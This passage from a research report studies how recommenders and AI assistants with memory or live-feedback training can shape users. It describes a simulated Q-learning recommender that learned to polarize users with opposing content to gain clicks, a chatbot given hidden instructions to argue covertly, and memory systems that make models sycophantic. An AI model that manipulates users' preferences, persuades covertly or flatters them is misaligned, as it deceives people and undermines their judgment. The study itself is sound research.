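where T₁ is the gap after the first session, T₂ the gap after the second, and γ is 0.95. A gap ten sessions later still counts for about 60% as much as the current one. This horizon depends on the person, because ten sessions may take two days for a heavy user and several weeks for an occasional one. Training also rewards immediate watch time and interactions such as likes and comments.

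At each request, the Kuaishou policy receives data on the user's age, gender, location and recent behaviour. It outputs eight weights, one for each predicted reaction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted scores. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a later Kuaishou method that accounts for the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a particular creator.

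| Source | What training rewards | Horizon | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* | Engagement on YouTube | Repeated visits, up to a set number of days | More engagement time per session over three weeks |
| Wu and colleagues | Satisfaction with videos watched on YouTube | A few days | Satisfaction metric up 0.21% at launch, then a further 0.66% with a better model of clicking and leaving |
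| Cai and colleagues | Quick return to Kuaishou, plus watch time and interactions | Many sessions, with γ = 0.95 per session | App openings up 0.45%, daily users up 0.2%, next-day retention up 0.053% |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | Long-term value of viewer–creator pairs | The lifetime of the relationship | On short video, watch time up 0.131% and weekly retention up 0.021% |

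Most of these gains are small, but each was measured against a recommender that engineers had already tuned, so we can infer little from them about how much the whole feed affects people. The viewer–creator method had a far larger effect in another test, on the live-streaming feed of Kuaishou's app Kwai. It raised total revenue by 38.64% over four months in 2024, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group.

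In the test by Cai and colleagues, the difference between the two groups in how often people opened the app grew for about 100 days. They attribute this to the policy's continued training. The difference would also grow if the new ranking were gradually getting users into the habit of opening the app, and the published curves fit either explanation. Kuaishou could distinguish between them by giving both groups the same ranker again and checking whether the difference persisted.

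The retention reward creates an influence incentive if habitual users return sooner and some available ranking makes people more habitual. This isn't necessarily harmful, since people also return to things they enjoy, and Kuaishou's researchers treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction. The policy's eight weights also limit what it can do. They let it favour videos that people watch for a long time over videos they comment on, but not directly pick a topic or an argument.

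Learning from live users is slow and risky, and each recommendation changes the person who receives it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), including co-authors at ByteDance, therefore trained a recommender on simulated reactions in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. They first trained a language model to predict how a user with a given history would respond to an item, then froze the model and used its predicted ratings as the reward. The recommender can try many items on the same simulated person, but the experiments rewarded only the predicted rating of a single item, so the horizon was again one step.

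### A simulated recommender that polarized its users

The live tests measured whether people watched more, were satisfied or came back, but not whether their preferences changed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) used a simulation to test whether a recommender would learn to change users' preferences if doing so brought more clicks.

They began with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The recommender's choice affects its record of the user's clicks, and the reward depends on that record. But the record does not fully determine what a person will do next. Two students may have clicked the same three articles about university politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the pictures. They will probably react differently to an article about federal politics.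 Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore added a hidden variable for the user's interests, which opens a second route from choice to reward:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → later reward

They call user tampering *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by tampering. A trained recommender *exploits* it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would make after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect interests. As with Bob, the incentive can exist even if training never produces the strategy.

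In the simulation, each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earned one point per click. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing items and a 10% chance of clicking anything else. Four other users ranged from moderate left to strong right. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the recommender one way to influence users, based on research into political polarization on social media. When a left-wing or right-wing user saw an item from the opposing side, that user became more likely to click on their own side's items, up to a limit of 75%.

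This can increase total clicks, as an example with an invented increase of 10% per exposure shows. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing items, it can expect 12 clicks from 30 recommendations. If it starts with seven right-wing items, it can expect less than one click from those, but the user then clicks left-wing items 75% of the time. The remaining 23 recommendations bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

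The recommender learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimates from experience. Its discount factor was 0.999, so the last recommendation counted nearly as much as the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run trying out centrist and left-wing items, which helped identify these users. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing items, although they rarely clicked them. In the second half, it switched to left-wing items and collected the extra clicks. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. The built-in effect did not apply to the centrist user, who mostly got items matching their initial preferences. The recommender used the same strategies with users it had not been trained on.

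For comparison, the researchers tried a crude rule that recommends sources at random for the first third of the run and then sticks with the most successful one. It earned about as much reward as the elaborate strategy, but repeated training still led to the elaborate strategy. The crude rule is not quite a baseline without tampering, because its random phase also shows users some opposing content and accidentally polarizes them.

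A simulation of this kind can show that a standard algorithm will use an available means of influence, but not whether real feeds offer one that is as strong and predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the means of influence into their simulation and made it effective within 30 recommendations. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best strategy, a guarantee that the deep networks used in industry lack. They acknowledge that their environment is highly abstract and reveals less about how tampering would look on a real platform.

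*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) followed up an earlier version of this work with agents deliberately rewarded for polarizing or depolarizing simulated users. This is closer to Chollet's fear of an operator who wants people to hold particular views. Sparr does not claim that such manipulation is happening, or even that current systems could do it.

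### Experiments on real users

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The sample was 4,965 people, according to PsyPost (2026). The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed. They worked independently of X, according to Bocconi University.

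Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved their political opinions to the right. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship.

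Switching off X's feed algorithm had no effect on political attitudes, according to the University of St.Gallen. If the algorithm influenced people only while it was on, their attitudes should have moved back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) concludes that initial exposure has persistent effects on attitudes and on which accounts people follow. The change in followed accounts is a plausible reason for the persistence, since the chronological feed shows posts from those accounts. In this case the algorithm seems to have changed the user state, and not only what people clicked while it was on.

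The asymmetry may also explain an earlier null result from Facebook and Instagram. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* recounts that Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched off the ranking algorithms and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured at intervals from two weeks to three months. Such an experiment tests whether removing a ranked feed reverses its influence, so it would miss any influence that had already become permanent. It would also miss indirect effects, such as people writing angrier posts because ranking rewards such posts.

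The same work on divisive content compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with tweets from the chronological timeline. Users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading the engagement-ranked tweets. These were reactions to individual tweets, though, and it is unclear whether they add up to a lasting change.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of feed content more directly in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025). Their browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Moving these posts up or down changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

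Experiments with YouTube recommendations found much less. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers gave participants a first video and then either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Participants watched five videos and answered a survey. The recommendations changed what they watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The first video did affect moderates. The researchers do not rule out that YouTube radicalizes people, because they did not test long exposure or especially susceptible viewers, and earlier versions of the recommender may have behaved differently.

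These results are compatible, because five videos are much less exposure than seven weeks of daily use, and the X experiment changed the whole feed. The measured effects are modest and differ by platform and by the direction of the switch, so the X result is a poor basis for estimating the effects of other feeds.

### Influence without optimization

None of this shows that X trained its feed to move opinions. Suppose that in 2023 conservative posts happened to attract more replies. A ranker scored on replies would have shown more of them, and some readers would have moved to the right. This could happen even if readers who moved wrote no more replies than before, in which case the change in opinion would be a side effect of choosing posts that score well.

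*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers compared the values expressed in posts in 715 US users' feeds with what the ranking amplified. They interpret the mismatch between the feed and users' values as reflecting conflicts within engagement. People react to posts that do not express what they say they care about, and a ranker scored on reactions learns from that.

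To show that the feed optimized for changed opinions, researchers would also need evidence that readers who had moved to the right produced more of the measured signal, and that training credited the posts that moved them. The rise in engagement in the X experiment is not enough, because better-chosen posts would raise engagement without changing anyone's opinions. The most direct test, which only the platform could run, would compare the actual ranker with one trained without any credit for changes in users. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison in their definition.

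The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If the shift is a side effect of counting replies, giving replies less weight should shrink it. But if changing users improves the model's score on its training objective, the model may learn another way to change them.

The null results are also limited because experiments on feeds have mostly measured political attitudes, while the deployed reinforcement-learning systems are rewarded for satisfaction, engagement and return visits. If those systems have learned to change people, the change is more likely to show up in habits, such as how soon someone reopens the app, than in views on immigration. A feed could make people use it much more habitually without changing their politics.

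### Measuring a platform's power from outside

Outsiders can rarely see a platform's logs or its training objective. Published code helps only partly, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* questions whether releasing some of X's code makes its algorithm clearer. Even the complete code would show only how a feed ranks posts, not how the ranking affects readers.

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure that needs neither code nor logs in *Performative Power* (2022). It is the largest average change that a platform could cause in its users by changing its algorithm:

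P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the group of users, and F is the set of changes the platform could make. For each user u, z(u) is the outcome under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is the outcome after change f. The sum runs over all users in U. The researcher chooses which outcome to measure, which can be clicks, purchases, opinions or return visits.

The X experiment gives a rough estimate of performative power. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised the share who prioritized the Republican issues by 4.7 percentage points. If the outcome is 1 for someone who prioritizes those issues and 0 for someone who doesn't, X's performative power over these people in this respect was at least about 0.047. The true value could be higher, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average and because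 X could use other rankings that have more effect.

Small changes to a page can also give a lower bound on the platform's power. If an item loses a fifth of its clicks when it drops from first to second place, the platform has at least that much power over clicks on the item. A browser extension like Piccardi's can make such changes at random for people who agree to take part, without the platform's help.

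Performative power measures what a platform could do to its users, whether or not any training process pushes it to do it. A newspaper that can change readers' opinions by rearranging its front page has performative power without a closed loop. To find evidence of a loop, outsiders would have to repeat the measurement over months or years and check whether the platform's actual ranking keeps moving towards arrangements that change users in ways that raise its score.

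## What does memory add to an assistant whose weights do not change?

Memory lets an assistant with fixed weights use what it observed about a person in earlier conversations. That strengthens the observe link, but the loop closes only if the person's reactions also change what the memory contains or which parts of it the assistant uses. Researchers have built such systems but have tested them only on simulated users. There is better evidence that memory makes assistants agree with their users more, which can entrench people's views even when nothing selects for that result.

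### A fixed model with no memory

An assistant's context window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the conversation so far. If a user complains that an explanation is too technical, the next one is usually simpler.

No process scores the user's response, and the next conversation starts from the same weights and the same system prompt. If a thousand people reject an explanation, the next person may well get the same one.

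A temporary loop can still form if the system prompt sets a goal. For example, if a developer tells the model to sell subscriptions, the model can treat each objection as a sign that its last argument failed and try another.

### Persuasion without learning

A model can change people's minds without memory or further training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

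The AI models raised agreement by about 14 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

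Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded people more, and the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all checkable claims. These results show how strong the act link is, but they give little evidence of how much the models gained from adapting to each person's replies, since human persuaders adapt too.

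When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a full-featured assistant, recruited registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

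One group kept the ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would mean shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

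The covert arguments were rare and brief. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw one, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. Sentences mentioning UBI came to about 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. Rarity does not fully explain the small estimate, because adjusting for people who never saw an argument only doubled it, to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect.

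The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as much as the attitude changes did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would shrink to about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the covert result.

This result is reassuring about one route to slow preference shaping, in which a company adds a hidden instruction to push a particular opinion. It is less informative about closed loops, because the chatbot did not learn which arguments worked, so the experiment had no update link. The chatbot also had to promote one policy, which it managed to mention in only 3.4% of conversations. A loop scored on return visits could instead affect how much people rely on the assistant, and it could do so in almost any conversation.

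The results suggest that some loops would select against covert political argument. People in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their actual use did not measurably fall. Velez and colleagues also generated openly persuasive replies to some of the same messages, and a reward model scored these lower than the covert replies. Training on approval or retention would probably discourage persuasion that annoys people, but not influence they enjoy.

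### How notes reach the next conversation

A typical memory system uses a language model to extract short statements from a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian", and stores them under the user's account. When the user returns, the system inserts some or all of these statements into the text the assistant reads before replying.

Products differ in what they store and how much of it they insert. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants increasingly use a simple design that puts all stored statements into the system prompt of each new conversation. Other systems search for statements related to the user's question, often by comparing embeddings, as X's feed does to match posts with readers. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three commercial systems. Mem0 keeps plain-text statements, Zep organises them as a graph,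 and MemOS adds details such as the period to which a statement applies.

Memory is a passive record if it stores facts about the user without regard to how well the assistant's actions worked. It strengthens the observe link, since the assistant no longer depends only on what the user mentions in the current conversation, and it can make replies more personal. But new notes do not generally move the assistant towards actions that score better.

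Knowing more about people does not automatically give an assistant more influence over them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no memory, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. Personalization did somewhat change how they sought advice and shared information. Memory has little time to build up in five days, so its effects could be larger after months of use.

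Users don't consistently prefer answers that draw on their memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 821 judgments by 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one with their personal information and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory in 39% of comparisons and the answer without it in 42%. When the model was told to use memories wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

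The same work trained a reward model on people's choices, and the model correctly predicted about 73% of clear preferences among people outside its training data. The reward model's score is a measured signal for memory use. A developer who trained an assistant to raise that score, or used it to choose among memory settings, would add an update link that ordinary memory lacks.

### Memory that learns from feedback

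Memory can supply the update link if users' reactions change its contents. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at Meta using a method called PAHF.

Suppose a user named Kate asks a household robot for her favourite drink. The robot searches its notes about her, finds nothing relevant, and asks her what it is. She says Coke, so the robot saves her answer and brings her one. The next day she is sleepy, gets another Coke, and says she prefers tea when she is tired. A language model checks whether this remark contains lasting personal information and condenses it into a note. If the new note closely resembles an old one, the model rewrites the old one. Otherwise it adds the new note to the store.

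All four links are present here. The agent observes Kate through her requests and its notes, acts, receives a correction, and becomes more likely to do what she accepts.

The researchers tested the agent on 40 simulated users with household tasks and 20 with shopping tasks. The agent first learned from feedback, then took a test without it. The researchers then changed the simulated users' preferences and repeated the process. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that each version completed correctly.

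| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory, with corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Memory, with both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse than an agent with no memory after preferences changed. It stopped asking because its outdated notes seemed to answer the question. This resembles the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues modelled, in which an assistant has an outdated picture of its user.

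Liang and colleagues prove that if preferences change K times and requests are otherwise unambiguous, an agent that uses corrections to revise its memory after the first error following each change makes a number of mistakes that grows only with K. Without corrections, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the total number of requests.

The method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* is closer to reinforcement learning. The numbers that it keeps for each user form a vector, which affects which saved preferences the assistant sees. Each note m gets the score

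score(m) = relevance(m) + z · vₘ

Here z is the user's vector and vₘ is the note's vector. Their dot product is larger when they point in similar directions. The assistant sees the highest-scoring notes and replies. The software then searches the user's next message for words such as "thanks" or "continue", which raise the reward, and "incorrect" or "redo", which lower it. Apart from constants that set the size of each step, the user's vector changes by

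g × (r − b) × (v_used − v_expected)

Here r is the reward, and b is a running average of that user's past rewards. The last bracket is the average vector of the notes the assistant used, minus the average vector expected under the current scoring. The factor g, between 0 and 1, estimates how much the choice of notes contributed to the reaction. After a better-than-usual reaction, z moves towards the notes the assistant used, so similar notes rank higher next time.

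This is a closed loop over one person, even though the language model's weights never change. The benefits were modest. In 3,600 sessions with simulated users, the assistant with memory solved 55.2% of tasks, compared with 54.3% without it, and users had to write about 17% less. The long-term vectors were still very small after 60 sessions, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

Both methods limit preference shaping, because PAHF records what users say they want and the vector method only chooses among their saved preferences. The vector method is also myopic, since it scores each choice only by the next message. But the reward could still favour some of a person's preferences over others. Suppose someone has asked once for blunt criticism of their work and another time for encouragement. If encouragement brings more thanks, the assistant will be shown that note more often, even if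 the person needs criticism.

Neither experiment could show whether the system would change its users, because the simulated users' preferences either stayed fixed or changed only when the researchers changed them.

### When an agent saves a user's claim

Personal agents increasingly decide for themselves what to save. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a claim a user makes in one conversation affects the agent's answers in the next. They wrote 1,600 tasks based on 100 claims. Each claim appeared as an opinion, a note to remember, a fact about the situation or a procedure for future use. The user revealed it over five messages in one of four ways, such as all at once or mixed into small talk.

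In one task, the user said that discarding belongings is never right and recommended a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept any notes the agent had written. In a new session, they asked for a decluttering guide for clients and then asked two more questions.

They ran the tasks with sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which give a model files and tools. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures: how much it sided with the claim, used the claim in its reasoning, treated the claim as fact, and extended the claim beyond its original scope. A run failed on a measure if any of its three answers scored 3 or more. *Downstream failure* is the average failure rate across the four measures.

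Downstream failure was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. An agent can happen to agree with a claim it no longer has access to, so the 32.5-point difference measures memory's effect better than the 68.1% does. Agents chose what to save, so some of this difference could come from claims they would have favoured anyway. But the difference was still 28.4 points among runs of the same task and 25.3 points among runs with the same model and framework.

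The agent often recorded a claim with more authority than the user had given it. In 38.8% of runs, it saved the claim as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure, and in 25.0% it left out where the claim came from. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of the claims that users presented as notes to remember, but only 23% of those they presented as opinions.

Saved claims also affected answers on other subjects. When a task's follow-up questions came from a different domain, the downstream failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one.

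Newer models mostly did better, as the downstream failure rates for four model families show.

| Older → newer model | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6-Sol | 70.8% → 15.2% | 53.5% → 12.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 → MiniMax-M3 | 37.5% → 35.3% | 76.2% → 36.5% |
| GLM-5.1 → GLM-5.3 | 69.6% → 23.9% | 20.7% → 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro → DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% → 16.0% | 56.0% → 10.5% |

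The framework can affect the failure rate as much as the model does. GLM-5.1 failed more than three times as often in Hermes-Agent as in OpenClaw, but MiniMax-M2.7 failed twice as often in OpenClaw.

Mao and colleagues emphasise that saving a claim still more than doubles the failure rate of the newest models, from 16.8% to 40.8%. Their predecessors' rate rose from 47.3% to 75.9%. The increase therefore shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points. The new models fail less often with or without a saved claim, but because their failure rate without one is so much lower, memory accounts for a larger share of the failures that remain.

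### What memory leaves out

An assistant could also learn about a user's beliefs by rereading the old conversation. Bensal and colleagues tested whether memory systems cause more sycophancy than rereading does. They simulated conversations in which users expressed a misconception about science or medicine, or defended an immoral action, and then gave the models a question with a correct answer. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without context but got wrong, in the user's favour, once it had the context.

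On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time when it saw the whole conversation. With memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The main problem seems to be extraction, which can keep a statement of what the user believes but drop the assistant's objection to it. In one comparison, when the simulated assistant criticised the user's mistaken view instead of supporting it, later sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. If the user accepted the criticism, sycophancy with Mem0 fell to 6.9%, so the memory did record a change of mind when the user stated it.

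Results from real users are in the same direction for some models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 queries each. They then gave five models descriptions of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be at fault. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

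Adding a profile of the student, condensed from the conversations, raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations instead raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Llama 4 Scout's rate rose 25 points with the full conversations and did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

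The profiles came with instructions to personalize, and those instructions may explain part of the increase. Even conversations unrelated to the user raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some models apparently become more agreeable when their context is long, whatever it contains.

Pulipaka and colleagues report the highest failure rates. They wrote sets of memories and placed them in the system prompts of 18 models. The median model inappropriately used memories from an unrelated domain in 53% of the cases designed to test this, and was sycophantic in 97% of the cases designed to test sycophancy. These figures don't estimate everyday failure rates, because the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts failed. Still, the specific memories clearly mattered, because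 randomly swapping them between cases cut cross-domain failures by a factor of 2 to 12.

### Reducing sycophancy from memory

The remedies in these studies change what the system writes down, what it inserts later, or how the model treats the notes. The studies measure sycophancy differently, so the rows below are comparable only within one source. The figures from Mao and colleagues are for MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, and those from Bensal and colleagues are for moral questions with Mem0.

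| Source | Remedy | Failure or sycophancy rate | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | User takes the claim back in conversation | 36.3% → 33.6% | Not reported |
| Mao and colleagues | User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 36.3% → 30.3% | Not reported |
| Mao and colleagues | Agent treats every note as unverified | 36.3% → 27.8% | Not reported |
| Mao and colleagues | Strong instruction against saving the claim | 35.3% → 29.3% | Not reported |
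| Bensal and colleagues | Warning that memories may be mistaken | 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 72.6% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Extraction includes the assistant's messages | 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Conversation summaries replace extracted notes | 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Insert only memories very similar to the question | 88% → 14% | Failure to use helpful memories 20% → 97% |
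| Pulipaka and colleagues | Another model selects the memories | Nearly unchanged | Failure to use helpful memories 19% → 27% |

Recording a claim properly may matter more than deleting it. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two rounds of correction, yet failures fell to roughly the level of runs that had saved nothing. The new session had no access to the correction itself, so the improvement presumably came from how the revised notes presented the claim.

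The results of the strong instruction against saving support the same conclusion. The instruction reduced the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%. Given this model's failure rates with and without a saved claim, that reduction alone should have lowered the overall failure rate by about 2 percentage points, but the rate fell by 6. The notes the agent still wrote were also less likely to overstate the claim.

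Summaries look like the best option in Bensal and colleagues' tests because they reduced sycophancy without reducing recall. But the model still switched to the user's answer about twice as often with summaries as with the full conversation. The researchers also expect summaries to work less well as histories grow, since their version cannot reconcile an old summary with new information. When the assistant's messages were included, Mem0 often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user believed.

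Filtering memories by similarity has a much bigger drawback. At the strictest setting that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, sycophancy largely disappeared because the model hardly ever received the memories it needed. They got a better balance with an automatically optimized prompt, which included instructions to judge whether each memory was relevant and not to treat the user's opinions as facts.

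### Why agreement is not optimization

These four memory studies measured what models wrote, and none tested whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs. It is reasonable to worry that they would, because someone who hears their own opinion from an assistant that seems independent may become more confident in it. This effect requires only a record of the opinion and a model that tends to agree.

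A passive memory pulls each user towards what that person said before, so two people with opposite opinions would both receive support. A loop that optimizes a score would instead favour whichever user state scored higher, and could push both people in the same direction. Bensal and colleagues' results fit the passive description, because the memory made the model defer to the user whether the user was right or wrong. When the simulated user's belief was correct, Mem0 led GPT-5.2 to correct its answers to most of the moral questions it had previously got wrong.

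Developers can reduce entrenchment from passive memory by improving the notes and making the model less agreeable. But if the system also learns from users' reactions, and users reward agreement, it may learn to agree in some other way after developers fix the notes.

### What tools add

An agent with access to a person's email, calendar or purchases can observe much more than the person chooses to tell it. Ordinary assistants already draw on some outside data. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that Meta's AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

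Tools also strengthen the act link. An agent that can send messages, book appointments and buy things affects a person's circumstances as well as what they read. If it declines invitations on someone's behalf for six months, that person may end up with a smaller social life without having read a persuasive argument.

The largest change may be in what the assistant can measure. A chat assistant learns that its advice worked only if the user comes back and says so. A calendar agent that suggests running at seven in the morning can check whether the user keeps moving the appointment, so it gets information about delayed effects without the user giving feedback.

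Tools do not by themselves give an agent a way to update its behavior. If the calendar agent keeps suggesting seven o'clock whatever happens, the loop stays open. If it saves a note that evening runs work better and schedules the next one accordingly, it closes the loop as PAHF does. There is little direct evidence on how such agents affect people. Liang and colleagues' agents performed household and shopping tasks for simulated users, Mao and colleagues scored written answers, and Pulipaka and colleagues left the study of agents with tools to future work.

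| Variant, all with fixed weights | Observe | Act | Measure | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The current conversation | Replies | The user's response is visible, but nothing scores it | Nothing that outlasts the conversation |
| Passive memory | Notes from earlier conversations as well | More personal replies | Usually no score | Notes change, but not towards what scored better |
| Memory revised by feedback | Notes or a learned user vector as well | More personal replies or actions | Corrections or a score from the next message | Notes or vector shift towards what the user accepted |
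| Tools added to any of these | Email, calendars, purchases and other records | Messages, bookings and purchases | Outcomes outside the conversation | None from the tools themselves |

Only feedback-revised memory closes the loop by itself, separately for each person. In practice, it can differ only slightly from passive memory. A note that a user lives in Leeds is a passive record, while a note that the user responds well to reassurance records the effect of the assistant's own behaviour. If the assistant then reassures that user more often, it is optimizing in a small way. A developer could turn a passive memory into a closed loop by adding one line to the note-writing instructions that tells the model to record what worked.

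## How does training on live user feedback work?

Training on live user feedback means recording how people respond to a deployed model, turning their responses into rewards or corrected answers, and using these to update the model's weights. People then use the updated model, and their responses can become the next training data. Meta, Tencent and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have done this in real products, at intervals ranging from two hours to about a month. Researchers have also built systems that update a model after a few replies, but they have tested how well these systems adapt to individuals only with simulated users.

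### Hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how a team at Meta made these hearts part of the training reward.

The team collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and oversampled those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the total. It then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a reply will get a heart.

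Training combined P[Love] with two rewards based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). The team trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring reply while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. One round of training took one to two days on 256 processors. The team then gave each version to a random group of users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

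| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 16% lower | 2.8% |

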